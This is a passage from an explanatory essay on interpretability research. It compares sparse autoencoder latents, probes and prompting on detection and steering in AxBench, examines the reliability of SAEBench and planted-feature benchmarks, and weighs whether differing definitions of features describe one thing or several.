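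Wang and colleagues also report that the correlation vanishes once they select the latents that most affect the model's confidence in its next token. But their figure, −0.069, is the correlation between interpretability and the percentage *improvement* from selection. An autoencoder that steers badly at first has more room to improve, so the best latents for steering could still be more interpretable than others.

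*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on individual concepts. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. Another language model wrote 144 training examples for each concept. In the detection test, a method had to recognise new texts containing the concept, including hard cases where a related word had a different sense. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Steering scores range from 0 to 2.

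| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| A direction trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Autoencoder latent with an existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder latent chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The first three methods are almost equally good at detection, but their steering scores differ by a factor of more than five. Part of the reason may be that a probe learns a direction for reading a concept, while the difference between averages estimates the direction for writing it. The result for the latents is even clearer, because choosing them with labelled examples greatly improved detection while steering got slightly worse. If both tests measured how close a latent was to the true feature, steering should have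 improved too.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels account for some of the autoencoders' low scores. Jørgensen and Hansen (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026) tried better labels. They matched latents to the tags people had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and kept the 50 best matches from each site. With these labels, steering was nearly as good as a standard fine-tuning method in *AxBench*, though still worse than prompting.

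Jørgensen and Hansen had also filtered out latents with little direct effect on the output, but skipping this step made only a modest difference. Latents that matched a tag well therefore tended to promote the same topic. This is good evidence that the criteria can agree for the best matches from a dictionary of 131,000 latents, but it does not extend to latents in general. The two latents for "green" show that latents with similar descriptions can have different effects.

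### Planted features

Some of the disagreement could come from bad tests. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six tests in SAEBench, a standard collection for evaluating autoencoders. The tests ranked very different autoencoders somewhat similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, but the correlation was only 0.08 for variants of one design. Even two versions of the same test, one using a single latent and the other using ten, had a correlation of −0.4. Two of the tests are probably just poor, since at some settings they gave lower scores the longer an autoencoder trained.

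Researchers check such tests by planting known features in artificial data. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated 768-dimensional activations from 16,384 known directions, with about 34 active at a time. Many of the features form trees, in which a specific feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained five types of autoencoder with 4,096 latents each.

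None of the sparse autoencoders recovered the features perfectly. The type that matched them best, Matryoshka, reproduced the activations poorly. Another type, matching pursuit, reproduced the activations better by exploiting the interference between features, without learning the features. The experiment by Korznikov and colleagues had also shown that an autoencoder can reproduce activations well without recovering the features.

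Other experiments differ on how bad the problem is, but their results are compatible. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that autoencoders generally fail to recover all the planted features unless very few are active at once. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) reports a new training method that recovers nearly all of 4,096 features in 128 dimensions, but its experiment used only three features at a time.

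When Chanin used planted features to check the SAEBench tests, one of the two poor tests gave higher scores to worse autoencoders at some settings. The method could not check automated labelling, because a random direction in artificial data has no meaning for a language model to describe. Like the toy models of superposition, planted features also can't show what a feature is.

### One thing or several?

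These results have two possible interpretations. The first is that the definitions are imperfect measures of the same thing. If so, better measures should agree more. Jørgensen and Hansen's finding that better labels went with better steering fits this interpretation. The unreliability of the SAEBench tests fits it too.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes another case in which a better method of analysis removed a disagreement. Earlier researchers had concluded that networks that multiply modulo a prime use all the frequencies, unlike networks that add. But multiplication can be turned into addition by writing each number as a power and adding the exponents. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 give every number from 1 to 6, with 3² = 2 and 3³ = 6, so 2 × 6 = 3²⁺³ = 3⁵ = 5. When the analysis used these exponents instead of the numbers themselves, it showed that the network needed only a few frequencies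 and that the larger number had come from the earlier method of analysis.

On the other reading, the definitions name different things. Williams and colleagues defend explanatory pluralism, the view that scientific understanding often requires several models for different aims. They would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

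The addition network favours this second reading. Better measurements would not reduce 113 answers, ten directions and five frequencies to a single number, because these all describe the same ten-dimensional activity. They are also useful for different purposes:

- To check that the network gives the right answer for each sum, one would group the inputs by their 113 answers.
- To prove a limit on the neurons' errors without trying every input, Yip and colleagues needed the rectangles.
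- To follow the network's learning, Nanda and colleagues needed the five frequencies. The loss calculated from these frequencies alone began to fall well before the network improved on new pairs, so it gave early notice of a change that the ordinary test loss did not reveal.

*AxBench* supports the same conclusion for language models. Detection and steering test different claims, as in the refusal example from Joshi and colleagues, so their results could differ even if both were measured perfectly.

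Pluralism doesn't justify every disagreement between lists of features. In the addition network, researchers can check that the different lists are compatible because all of them can be derived from one account of the computation. Anyone who knows the five circles can calculate where each of the 113 answers lies and predict what removing a frequency will do. Nobody can yet derive a language model's latents, directions and circuits from one account, so when two lists of its features disagree, it is often unclear whether they describe the same computation in different ways or one of them is wrong.
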